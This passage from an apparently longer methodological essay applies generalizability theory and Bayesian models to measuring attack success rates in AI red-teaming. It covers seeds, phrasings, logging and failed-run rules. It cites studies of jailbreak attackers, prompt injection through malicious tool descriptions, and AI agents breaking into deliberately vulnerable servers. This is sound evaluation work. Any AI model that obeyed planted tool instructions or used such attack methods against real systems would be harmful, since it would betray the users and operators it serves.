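| Scenario by seed | 0.160 | (0.160 − 0.080) / 4 | 0.020 |
| Scenario by phrasing | 0.130 | (0.130 − 0.080) / 5 | 0.010 |
| Residual | 0.080 | | 0.080 |

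The phrasing row subtracts the scenario-by-phrasing mean square to isolate the effect of phrasing itself. Phrasing averages also differ because of the residual and because some phrasings suit some scenarios better than others, and that mean square contains both sources of variation. The scenario row subtracts two interaction mean squares that both contain the residual, so it adds 0.080 back to correct for subtracting the residual twice.

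Subtraction can give a negative variance estimate. If the phrasing mean square had been 0.110, the estimate would have been (0.110 − 0.130)/100, or −0.0002, although a variance can't be negative. The usual remedy is to replace the estimate with zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a G study of automated essay scoring with 14,400 scores, did this before computing its reliability coefficients. A zero obtained this way means the component was too small for the pilot to detect, and the true value may still be large enough to matter. Software that fits such models by maximum likelihood often sets these estimates to zero without a warning. On the programming benchmark USACO, Hardy and colleagues' conventional fit put the variance between models at exactly zero, while a Bayesian fit to the same data put it at about 5% of the total.

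A variance component estimated from only a few levels is very uncertain, even when the pilot is large. The 400 conversations in the example contain only four phrasings, so the phrasing component has three degrees of freedom. If phrasing effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the component runs from about 0.0004 to 0.07, and adding more scenarios would do little to narrow it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a simulation of a similar study with three phrasings of a judge's instructions. The method recovered the right components on average over 200 repetitions, but the estimate from any one study was imprecise because there were only three phrasings.

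### Fifty scenarios and one seed

A D study uses the components to predict the precision of some other design. The tester divides each component by the number of different levels that the average covers:

error variance = σ²(h)/n(h) + σ²(w)/n(w) + σ²(s)/n(s) + σ²(hw)/[n(h)n(w)] + σ²(hs)/[n(h)n(s)] + σ²(e)/[n(h)n(w)n(s)n(r)]

Now suppose the full evaluation has 50 scenarios, but only one phrasing, one attacker seed and one run per scenario. Many evaluations are designed this way because it takes the fewest runs to cover a lot of scenarios.

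| Source | Component | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.040 | 50 | 0.0008 |
| Phrasing | 0.004 | 1 | 0.0040 |
| Attacker seed | 0.006 | 1 | 0.0060 |
| Scenario by seed | 0.020 | 50 | 0.0004 |
| Scenario by phrasing | 0.010 | 50 | 0.0002 |
| Residual | 0.080 | 50 | 0.0016 |
| Total | 0.160 | | 0.0130 |

The standard error is the square root of 0.0130, or 0.114. The usual binomial formula gives √(0.20 × 0.80/50), or 0.057, which is half as large.

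All 50 results share one phrasing and one seed, but the binomial formula divides the whole 0.160 by 50, as if each result had its own. The standard deviation between seeds is √0.006, or 7.7 percentage points, so a seed one standard deviation better than average raises a 20% success rate to about 28%. This shift applies across all scenarios, so averaging over them does not reduce it. Phrasing and seed together account for only 6% of the variance of a single result, but 77% of the error variance of the average.

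The 50 results would not reveal this, because a lucky seed raises them all together without changing their spread. The tester needs data from several seeds to estimate the size of the seed effect. Adding scenarios would not help much, since the standard error could never fall below 0.100. Treating the scenarios as fixed would remove only the 0.0008 of variance, which leaves a standard error of 0.110. An attacker that starts afresh in each scenario would give a more reliable average, because its seed effects would average out along with the scenario effects.

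*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows the same effect in real data, with judge models and prompt wordings in place of attacker seeds. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing had three judge models score 4,676 of these matches with five wordings of the instructions, and treated the average over all 15 combinations as the correct value. He then computed ordinary 95% confidence intervals using one judge and one wording. With 100 matches, the intervals contained the correct value about as often as they should. With 2,000 matches, they did so only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the average for that one judge and wording. In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard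 errors were 53% to 70% too small.

### Absolute and relative error

The standard error of 0.114 applies to a verdict such as "the success rate is below 5%". Such a verdict depends on the absolute error, which is the difference between the observed success rate and the universe score. Everything that moves the observed rate contributes to this error.

To judge whether a target is "safer than the previous version", the tester needs the relative error, which is the error in a target's position compared with other targets. If all targets face the same 50 scenarios, and those scenarios happen to be easy to attack, every success rate goes up, but the comparison stays the same because only effects that differ between targets can distort it.

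Each kind of error has a reliability coefficient, which compares it with the true variance between targets, σ²(t):

absolute coefficient (Φ) = σ²(t) / [σ²(t) + absolute error variance]

relative coefficient (Eρ²) = σ²(t) / [σ²(t) + relative error variance]

Suppose the targets' true success rates in the invented example have a variance of 0.010, which is a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The absolute coefficient is then 0.010/(0.010 + 0.0130), or 0.43.

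The relative coefficient requires data from several targets, because a study of one target can't show which effects the others share. Suppose that all targets share half of the variance from the scenario, phrasing and seed main effects, and none from the interactions. The main effects contribute 0.0108 to the error variance, so 0.0054 cancels when targets are compared, and 0.0076 of the total error variance remains. The relative coefficient is then 0.010/(0.010 + 0.0076), or 0.57. The standard error of a difference between two targets is √(2 × 0.0076), or 12 percentage points, so even with this cancellation two targets would have to differ by about 24 points before the difference was clear.

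The errors cancel only if the tester uses the same scenarios, phrasing and seed for every target. With an adaptive attacker, even using the same seed may not help much, because the attacks diverge as soon as two targets reply differently.

Absolute coefficients are never higher than relative ones and can be far lower. In Hardy and colleagues' data, the absolute coefficient was lower on all nine benchmarks and stayed near zero on several, even when adding tasks improved the ranking. They concluded that the data could not support any reliable absolute scores. A stable ranking therefore doesn't show that a success rate is reliable enough to compare with a fixed limit.

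Both coefficients also depend on how different the targets are. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found coefficients of at least 0.80 on every dimension it measured except safety, where it found 0.60. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on safety, which left little true variance to detect, though the raters disagreed no more about safety than about the other dimensions. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a study of the brands that language models recommend, got 0.96 from five runs on each of 250 different questions, but 0.27 from five runs on each of five versions of one question. For judging whether a target's success rate is above or below a fixed limit, the standard error is more useful than either coefficient, because the uncertainty in that rate doesn't depend on how similar the other targets' rates are.

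Coefficients estimated from only a few targets are imprecise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that the variance between systems has only one fewer degree of freedom than the number of systems, even when the error has tens of thousands. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with more than 60,000 scored evaluations, and found a coefficient of 0.251 for a combined safety score, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Gringras argues that an interval this wide is enough reason not to base release decisions on such a score.

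### Yes-or-no outcomes

The calculations so far assume the success rate goes up and down by fixed amounts, which can't be quite right for a probability. In the invented example, two standard errors on either side of 20% give an interval from about −3% to 43%.

The usual solution is to work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which can take any value. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 2% to only 5%. On the probability scale, a phrasing that had this effect in every scenario would appear to work much better in some than in others, and the analysis would show an interaction between scenario and phrasing that is absent on the log-odds scale. Converting the standard error of 0.114 to log-odds gives an interval from about 6% to 50%, which contains only possible values.

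A generalized linear mixed model applies the earlier equation to log-odds:

log[p/(1 − p)] = μ + H(h) + W(w) + S(s) + HW(h,w) + HS(h,s)

Each attack then succeeds with probability p. The model is "mixed" because it can contain both fixed and random effects. It also handles missing combinations and unequal numbers of runs, which make subtracting mean squares awkward, but it requires more assumptions. Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, and the intervals were narrower.

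The statistical models also estimate how consistent the answers are, which an average score doesn't show. NIST compares two tasks on which a set of language models scored about 83%. One consists of word problems about simple tables, and the other involves judging whether an argument is logically valid. The language models were more consistent when they repeated the same table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. If these were attack results, the table task would resemble a target with a few weaknesses that can be exploited reliably, and the logic task would resemble one where an attack's success depends more on chance.

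The choice between a linear and a log-odds scale can change which source of variation looks largest. In Hardy and colleagues' data, every model scored below 10% on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. The residual made up 58% of the variance in a linear analysis but 15% in a log-odds analysis, while the share due to differences between tasks rose from 24% to 77%. Hardy and colleagues conclude that linear models overstate noise in pass-or-fail data. The difference can be small on easier material. When Messing refitted a linear analysis of multiple-choice questions, on which the models scored about 84%, the largest component went from 72.2% to 71.4%, and the share due to prompt wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

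Attack success rates are often as low as the SciCode scores, so the warning matters for red teaming. But it applies more to the relative sizes of the variance sources than to the standard error. On the log-odds scale, the residual variance of a yes-or-no result is fixed by convention at π²/3, or 3.29, so the linear and log-odds percentages are shares of different totals. A scenario with a 10% success rate gives noisy results when an attacker tries it once, and a linear analysis correctly counts that noise. The mean-square method doesn't require normally distributed results, and its standard error for an average success rate remains correct. The linear variance components are less useful for predicting results on another target, because they shrink as the success rate approaches zero.

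To get an overall success rate from log-odds, testers also have to convert each scenario's log-odds to a success rate before averaging. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in one scenario and 50% in another. The average success rate is 26%, but the average of the two log-odds corresponds to only 12.5%. Reading the overall success rate directly off μ would therefore make the target look safer than it is.

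### Small samples

Long attacks by agents are expensive, so a tester may be able to afford only a few per scenario. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a method and software from the UK AI Security Institute for such cases. They recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where standard tests such as the t-test become unreliable.

HiBayES fits log-odds models by Bayesian methods. The tester states in advance which values of each parameter are plausible (the prior), and the software combines this with the data to produce a range of values with probabilities attached. Luettgau and colleagues show why this range is useful with an example about thresholds. If a developer has set a limit of 25%, it makes little sense to treat a rate of 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. A Bayesian analysis can instead give the probability that the true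 rate is above the limit.

The models are hierarchical. They treat scenarios as members of a common population, so the results from all scenarios inform the estimate for each one. This is called partial pooling. The beta distribution from SABER gives a simple version. With the mean of 0.20 and the scenario variance of 0.040 from the invented example, and ignoring phrasing and seed, its parameters are α = 0.6 and β = 2.4. If c of three attempts succeed, the estimated success rate for a scenario is (0.6 + c)/6. A scenario that the attacker broke all three times gets 60% instead of 100%, and one that it never broke gets 10% instead of zero. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses mixtures of such distributions to evaluate a single fixed system, and reports better accuracy than competing methods on real benchmark data.

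Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it also pulls the worst scenario's estimate towards the rest. If the attack really works every time in that scenario, 60% is far too low. A tester should report the raw counts alongside the pooled estimates.

With little data, the prior also has a strong influence. In one worked example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior under which groups of questions typically differ by around 0.1 in log-odds. This did no harm because they had thousands of answers. At a success rate of 20%, however, 0.1 in log-odds is only 1.6 percentage points, while the scenarios in the invented example have a standard deviation of 20 points. With three attempts per scenario, such a prior would make very different scenarios look almost the same. Luettgau and colleagues advise simulating data from the prior before fitting the model, which would expose the problem.

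Their rule for declaring two systems equivalent, that one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's, is harder to defend. With few runs, an interval can be wide enough to contain almost any other. A developer who ran only three attacks on a new version could therefore conclude that it was as safe as the old one. A better test is to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and to declare the versions equivalent only if the whole interval for the difference falls within that margin.

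### Are phrasings and attackers random draws?

The theory assumes that the levels of a random facet are sampled from a universe, and critics can fairly object that no such universe exists for phrasings or attackers. Nobody has a list of all possible phrasings, and the four or five that a tester thinks of probably resemble one another more than they resemble what a stranger would write. Attacker models are even less like a random sample, since testers choose them for their strength, price or availability. On this view, the phrasing component describes the tester's habits, and a standard error based on it has no clear meaning.

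Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, gives the traditional reply that the investigator decides what belongs to the universe. The theory allows different investigators to define it differently. The result applies only to the universe the tester chose, so the tester has to describe it well enough for readers to judge whether they care about it.

Messing proposes a more practical condition for prompts. His analysis assumes that repeated runs and prompt wordings are exchangeable, that effects add up with no interactions beyond pairs, and that the random effects are independent with a mean of zero. Wordings are exchangeable if there is no reason to expect any particular one to behave differently from the others. Messing therefore requires all wordings to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. In simulations that broke the assumptions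 in four ways, the bias was at most 9%.

In the multiple-choice study, the estimated effect of prompt wording depended heavily on which prompts were treated as exchangeable. One of five prompts lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded that prompt, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. If he had kept it and counted the cut-off responses as wrong, the share would have been 70%. The exclusion seems right, because the prompt asked for something different. But because this decision changed the estimate so much, testers should write down their rule for what counts as a rewording before they see any results.

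Researchers disagree on which prompt differences to treat as samples from one population and which to treat as separate factors. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample from the strategies in common use: basic prompts, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and prompts that imitate document retrieval. Messing would treat a switch to step-by-step reasoning as a separate factor in the design, because it may change what the test measures. His position is safer for red teaming, where an instruction to plan ahead could make the attacker stronger.

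Testers can also sample phrasings at random by writing down the content that every phrasing must have, having a language model generate a few hundred versions, removing those without that content, and drawing from the rest. The universe is then whatever that procedure produces. That universe is narrow, but another team could sample from it again.

Attacker models are better treated as fixed than as a random sample. Messing treats models this way because researchers choose them deliberately and rarely want to generalize to a population of models. A tester with three attackers can report the success rate for each without claiming anything about a fourth. Such a claim could be badly wrong, since CAISI's new attacks worked far more often than the existing ones. A real adversary will also look for the attacker and phrasing that work best, so the average success rate may be the wrong quantity to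 estimate.

Attacker seeds and target sampling do not have this problem. A random-number generator produces the seeds, and anyone can draw more from the same source. The variance components for both have a clear meaning even if a tester rejects everything else in the model.

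## Setting up runs so that the sources of variation can be separated

The invented pilot had one conversation for each combination of 20 scenarios, 4 phrasings and 5 attacker seeds, so its residual of 0.080 combines several sources of variation. No analysis can separate them afterwards, because no two conversations in the pilot differ in only one of these sources. A tester has to plan for such pairs before the first run.

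### Separate random streams

The attacker, the target and the judge should each have their own random-number generator. If they share one, a single extra token in the target's reply shifts every random number the attacker gets afterwards, so the tester can't vary the target's draws while holding the attacker's fixed. Even a judge meant to be deterministic needs its own generator. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, the judge was meant to run at temperature 0, but it still gave different verdicts when it scored the same attempt again.

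A simple method is to compute each generator's seed from a label containing the role, scenario, phrasing, attacker seed and run. The attacker's label leaves out the run number, so its random stream stays the same when the target's changes. When a provider doesn't accept a seed, the tester can have the attacker write several plans or opening messages, save them, and treat each saved text as one level of the seed facet.

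Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that a seed reproduces an output only if the model, its full input, the sampling settings and the numerical environment are also the same. A seed also can't prevent a web page or database from changing between runs, so Hydari and Iqbal recommend snapshots or recorded tool results for targets that use real tools.

### Why temperature 0 does not make runs repeat

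*LLM-42* (2026) explains that setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draws, but server load still causes rounding differences, which spread from layer to layer and token to token. The software Thinking Machines used to make all 1,000 texts identical is slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short texts.

How much results vary between repeated runs depends on the task. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three hosted models ten times at temperature 0 on each of 150 short tasks that required calling the right software function. For the three models, the result changed between runs on only 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% of the tasks.

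Attacks on agents can be much less repeatable. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) studied Agent Security Bench, 400 cases that offer the target a malicious tool whose description contains planted instructions. The attack texts are fixed, so differences between runs come from the target and the test software. On a server that handled one request at a time at temperature 0, an identical rerun changed no verdicts for any of seven open models. With ordinary batching, a rerun changed 1.4% to 6.3% of verdicts for four models. Through commercial interfaces, it changed 13.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

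The perfect repeatability held only within one running copy of the server. On another benchmark, two copies with identical settings disagreed on 116 of 397 verdicts.

Under batching, a rerun with a new seed changed 6.7% to 15.1% of verdicts, including changes caused by the server's own variation. Python uses this seed, which is unrelated to any attacker, to order certain collections, and the benchmark happened to pass its list of tools through one of them. The seed therefore determined whether the malicious tool came first or last in the list the target received.

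Sorting the tools alphabetically would make the runs consistent but biased, because the malicious tools have capitalised names, which the computer sorts first. On one target, the attack success rate was 48.2% with sorted tools and 29.5% with the order reversed. Bounite and Iklassov used a recorded key to generate a random tool order for each case, and the average success rate over twelve keys was 38.1%. Fixing an arbitrary setting makes a result repeatable, but the result may not be typical.

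### Crossing the conditions

The plan can be a table with one row per conversation, giving the scenario, phrasing, attacker seed and run number. Every general phrasing should appear with every scenario. If one phrasing ran only on fraud scenarios and another only on self-harm scenarios, the tester could not tell whether a difference came from the phrasing or the topic. The tester should also run the rows in random order, so that heavy server load or an unannounced model update does not affect one phrasing more than the others.

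To compare two targets or defences, the tester should run both under the same conditions. Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that repeats the user's task after every tool result. On one target, it appeared to lower the success rate by 4.5 points with one Python seed and 1.8 with another. They then ran the target with and without the defence under the same eight random tool orders. The success rate was lower with the defence under all eight, by 4.8 points on average.

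Attacker seeds can be crossed with scenarios only if the attacker carries something from one scenario to the next. Apart from training, this can be a memory kept across scenarios, or one good attack that the attacker searches for and then uses everywhere. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) uses the second approach. Under each seed, an attacker model revises its attack over many rounds, and the researchers then apply the best version to a common set of 60 questions per task. They calculate confidence intervals by simulating 10,000 repeats of the study, drawing new samples of both searches and questions each time.

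In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), the attacker keeps its feedback for up to 15 rounds against one scenario. If the tester clears that memory before the next scenario, the attacker can't carry any advantage into it.

When each scenario starts with fresh, independent calls to the attacker, seeds are nested in scenarios, even if the tester reuses the same seed numbers. The analysis then uses one component for seeds within scenarios instead of separate seed and scenario-by-seed components. In the invented example, this component would be 0.006 + 0.020, or 0.026. With 50 scenarios and one seed in each, the standard error would be 8.4 points instead of 11.4. A tester who assumed nesting for an attacker trained from a single seed would report 8.4 points and understate the uncertainty.

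In Bounite and Iklassov's data, when one Python seed set the tool order in all 400 cases, the variance of the success rate between runs was 1.7 times what independent cases would give. When each case had its own random order, the ratio was 0.9.

### How many levels to sample

The pilot's estimate of the seed component, from five seeds, is almost as rough as its estimate of the phrasing component, from four phrasings. If seed effects are normally distributed too, the 95% interval for their variance comes from the chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of seeds. It runs from about 0.36 (4/11.14) to 8.3 (4/0.484) times the estimate.

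| Number of seeds | Lower limit (times the estimate) | Upper limit (times the estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 39 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.8 |

These limits assume that the tester knows each seed's average success rate exactly. In practice, those averages are noisy, and subtracting the noise widens the interval. For the invented pilot, the seed component of 0.006 could be anywhere from about 0.0009 to 0.064. The standard deviation between seeds could therefore be as small as 3 percentage points, which hardly matters, or as large as 25, which would make any result from a single seed useless.

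*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* evaluates 256 attempts for each of three training seeds. Although this gives 768 attempts in total, the variance between trained attackers is estimated from only three seeds, so its upper limit is at least 39 times the estimate.

If seeds are the main concern, a tester could divide the same 400 conversations among 10 scenarios and 20 seeds, with two runs of each combination and a single phrasing. The limits in the table would then be 0.58 and 2.1, but the tester could not estimate how much results vary with phrasing. If the attacker needs a separate training run for each seed, 20 seeds may not be feasible. With fewer seeds, it is safer to plan the main evaluation using a value for seed variation well above the pilot's estimate.

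A small pilot can still show where to spend money. In Messing's simulations under his standard assumptions, pilots always identified the design change that would improve precision most. In a test on real data, a small sample led to broadly the same recommendations as a full run eight times its size. A rough ranking of the variance components is enough to decide whether to add judges or phrasings, but a confidence interval depends on their actual sizes.

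### At least two runs per cell

A cell is one combination of scenario, phrasing and attacker seed. If each cell is run only once, run-to-run variation can't be separated from effects specific to that combination. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* had only one score per cell, so it had to count the four-way interaction as error.

Running each cell twice separates run-to-run variance from the variance that belongs to particular combinations. If an attack succeeds with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single result, so half the share of cells that disagree estimates the run-to-run variance. Suppose the invented pilot had two runs in each of its 400 cells, and the two disagreed in 48 of them, or 12%. The estimated run-to-run variance would be 0.06, and the other 0.02 of the residual would belong to particular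 combinations. Further runs of the same cells would reduce only the error from run-to-run variance.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from eight standard benchmarks by adding typos, extra spaces and punctuation, or by paraphrasing them. They ran each model once on each version of a question. For each model, they then divided the variance in correct answers into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones.

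This method counts any run-to-run variation as an effect of wording. A model might have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the wording. With ten versions of each question and one run of each, the method would on average attribute 90% of the variance to wording and 10% to question difficulty, although neither has any effect. A second run of each version would reveal the mistake, because two runs with the same wording would disagree as often as two runs with different wordings.

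Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figure an upper bound on the effect of wording. The overstatement may be small in their study because the model only has to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, and because they ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0. The same design would be much more misleading for long attacks on a target that samples its replies.

Chen and colleagues ran each of four wordings five times, so the effect of wording can be separated from the variation between reruns. Their published figures imply that two runs with the same wording disagreed on about 0.1% of tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With different wordings, the figures were 2.5%, 1.0% and 3.5%. Wording clearly mattered for the first and last models, but for Llama 3.3 70B it added no visible variation beyond that between reruns. Chen and colleagues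 conclude that wording mattered far more than reruns on all three models. However, they compared the spread of single results with the spread of whole-run averages, which vary much less.

Repeating runs without varying the phrasing makes results look more reliable than they are. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* simulates a judge that always gives the same score for the same instructions. Its reliability coefficient is 1.000 when only the scoring is repeated, but falls to 0.865 when the instructions also vary.

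### What to log

The log should contain everything needed to rebuild a conversation at any point, including the exact input each model received, with system messages and tool lists, and every reply, tool result and judge score. If the attacker plans privately or rolls back, the log should also include its reasoning and the discarded branches. Each run should record its random-stream labels, the version of the test software, the reason it ended, and the model version that the provider reports. Chen and colleagues' software stops the experiment if the reported model version changes.

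Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, describes two logging problems that are easy to repeat. He ran nine models 2,128 times in all on business-software tasks to see how often they did irreversible damage, with a fresh database for each run. The logs showed a limit of 16,384 tokens per reply, but the real limit was 4,096 because the logged setting never reached the provider. The software also recorded each batch only when it finished, so after a pause and a crash, some early batches had no record of which software version had produced them. Testers can avoid both problems by logging the settings as sent and writing each batch's record before its first run.

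### A rule for failed runs

Some runs will crash or stop early, and the tester should decide how to count them before seeing any results. Agent Security Bench counts every error as a failed attack. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the server rejected every request because of a formatting problem, so the benchmark reported a success rate of 0%, as if the target had resisted every attack.

Partial failures are harder to notice. With a defence that puts markers around the user's task, the server rejected 71 of the 400 cases for one target. The benchmark counted these as failed attacks and reported an attack success rate of 30.0%, close to the 30.5% without the defence. But among the 320 cases that reached the model in every run of the comparison, the defence raised the rate from 30.3% to 35.6%. Bounite and Iklassov recommend adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", and reporting how many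 cases receive it. The tester can also give lower and upper limits by counting all inconclusive cases first as failed attacks and then as successful ones, which gives 30.0% and 47.8% for the run with 71 rejections.

The scoring rule should depend on why the run stopped and what had already happened. If the attacker reaches its turn limit without success, the attack failed, because the limit is part of the attacker's resources. If the network fails halfway through, the run has no result unless the attack had already succeeded. Khurdi counted a run as damaging if the agent did the damage before the error.

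He also decided in advance to discard and rerun any cell in which more than 20% of runs had errors. Three cells exceeded that limit, but he kept them and disclosed this. In one of them, all nine runs with errors had done damage before the errors occurred. Among the cells with damage in his main test group, a single run would miss the damage 57.5% of the time on average. Dropping that cell would have raised the figure to 62.5%.

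Rerunning failed runs is reasonable if the rule for doing so leaves no room for choice. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), one of 192 simulations stopped with a network error. The researchers allowed a rerun only for that failure, not for malformed or inconvenient answers. Even with the same seeds, the new run differed from the old one before the crash, so they replaced the whole run instead of joining a new ending to the old beginning. Reruns can still introduce bias if long conversations crash more often, because the completed set will then contain too many short ones. Counting reruns for each phrasing and target would help reveal this.

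### Isolating the target's randomness

When an attack is a single message, the tester can resend the same text many times, as Freenor and colleagues did, with a new target stream for each copy. The estimate should leave out the reply that led the tester to choose the text, because that success was partly luck and including it would make the rate too high. The method also works for the saved attacks from *Adaptive Adversaries*. Although the attacker adapts over several rounds, the target gets a fresh request in each round, and each saved text is complete in itself.

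Replaying the attacker's recorded messages fails when the attacker was responding to the target's replies. Suppose the target refused at turn 3 of the original conversation, and the attacker argued against the refusal in its next message. If the target agrees at turn 3 of the replay, that recorded message no longer fits the conversation, and the rest of the replay is meaningless.

The solution is to freeze the transcript at a chosen turn. The tester restores everything the target had seen, up to and including the attacker's message, and asks for the next reply many times. The replies then differ only because of the target's sampling and the servers. This is worth doing at several turns, because the target may refuse almost every time at one and only some of the time at another. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) found similar variation between points in coding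 agents' runs. The agents tried various next actions from some points and repeated the same one from others.

To see how much a given turn matters for the final result, the tester lets each copy of the conversation continue to the end with the attacker running as well. This requires restoring the attacker's private notes too, and the results now include the attacker's later choices. If V is the chance of success from a frozen point, then for runs of the same cell

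variance of the result = variance of V between frozen points + average of V(1 − V)

The first term is the variance due to what happened up to that turn, and the second is the variance due to what happens later. Suppose that by turn 5, half of the conversations have a 90% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance. The total variance is 0.25 and the variance of V is 0.16, so 64% of the variance comes from the first five turns. If the tester runs only a few continuations from each point, they have to correct for the noise in each estimate of V, which would otherwise inflate the first term.

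Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with coding agents that had failed to repair software. For each failed attempt, they reran the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and checked every output against the original. They then gave the agent its recorded messages, with nothing added, and let it continue with a new seed and its remaining number of steps. They started with 8 continuations at each checkpoint and increased this to 32 around the largest drop in the chance of success. Mapping one attempt took 331 continuations on average. As a check, they compared continuations from the beginning with ordinary runs.

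Reading the transcripts was a poor substitute for measuring where the agent's chance of success fell. Shen and colleagues asked four leading models to mark the first mistake in each failed attempt. At 64 of the 95 marked steps they tested, the agent's chance of success did not drop.

Rebuilding the environment did not always work. For one agent, Shen and colleagues could restore 70 of 94 attempts, and the others printed values that changed from run to run. *MiRL* (2026), which restarts agents from recorded mistakes to train them, also discards any attempt whose commands don't reproduce the original output exactly. The results therefore describe only environments that behave predictably. Petri largely avoids the problem because its attacker invents the tool results and the transcript contains everything the target has seen.

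Frozen transcripts can also reduce the number of runs needed to compare two targets, since both start from the same point and random variation in the earlier turns cancels out. But the transcript contains replies that only one of the targets wrote. If the other target would have refused at turn 2, its behaviour at turn 6 of that transcript is little evidence of how often an attacker would get that far.

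## How much results change when the same attacker is run again

The simplest test of repeatability is to run one attacker against one target many times with the same instructions. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Galip Erdem did this 100 times for each of four attacker models. The target was a server with three deliberately weak services (a web shop, a remote login and a file store). An attacker fully succeeded if it broke into all three within 25 steps. The services were ordinary software, not language models, and fixed rules scored the logs, so no variation came from sampling in the target or from a judge model.

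| Attacker | Full successes in 100 runs | 95% interval | What happened in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 77–91% | Quit within three steps (8), ran out of steps (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 51–70% | Provider errors (39) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 46–65% | Ran out of steps (23), declared the job finished too soon (21) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 18–34% | Declared the job finished too soon (52), quit within three steps (20), ran out of steps (3) |

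A tester would learn little about most of these attackers from one run. Two runs of GPT-4o-mini would have different outcomes 49% of the time (2 × 0.56 × 0.44), almost as often as two coin flips. How repeatable the result looks also depends on the rule for success. GPT-4o-mini broke into at least one service in all 100 runs, so under a looser rule that counted this as success, its result would be the same every time. It would also rank above Gemini Flash-Lite, which broke into at least one service in 92 runs.

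Claude's 61% mostly reflects an outage. Anthropic's servers returned an overload error on 91 of Claude's 1,135 calls. The test software logged these errors as refusals instead of retrying the calls, and it ended any run in which one came after the first two steps. An earlier draft of the paper therefore reported that Claude refused in 42% of runs. Erdem corrected this after reading the logs, which showed that all 91 "refusals" were the same error message and had arrived in about half a second, much faster than Claude's real replies.

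The other 58 runs had no such errors, and Claude fully succeeded in all of them, for a 95% interval of about 94% to 100%. The 61% counts the truncated runs as failed attacks, so it underestimates Claude's success rate when its provider is working. Erdem argues that the outage did not bias the rate, because it had nothing to do with the model's behaviour. The outage also got worse during the night. Claude broke into the web shop in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50, so a tester who had stopped halfway would have reported a higher break-in rate.

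Other differences make it hard to compare the four models. Claude ran at temperature 1.0 because the software never set a value for it, while the others ran at 0.3. The three commercial models received only about the last five exchanges of their history, while Qwen received all of it. Two of the models attacked one server, and the other two attacked an identical copy.

These problems matter less for measuring how much one attacker varies from run to run. But the software prompted attackers to move on when they got stuck, which probably made the runs more alike. A scanning tool also kept its results from earlier runs, so the runs were not fully independent. All 400 runs used the same prompt and the same three weaknesses, so the intervals in the table don't show how the success rates would change with a differently worded prompt or another target.

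### Counts of findings

Some attackers search for weaknesses and report how many they found. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) adapted Go-Explore, a search method first used on video games, to attack an agent running on GPT-4o-mini with tools for files, email and the web. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and returns to them to try new steps. A "finding" was any episode that set off an automatic detector.

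Bhatt and colleagues tested two ways for the search to decide whether two situations are the same. The simple version compared only the names of the tools the agent had used, and the detailed version also compared the messages and results. They ran each version for 90 seconds with each of five seeds.

| Seed | Findings, simple version | Findings, detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
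| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 4.6 |

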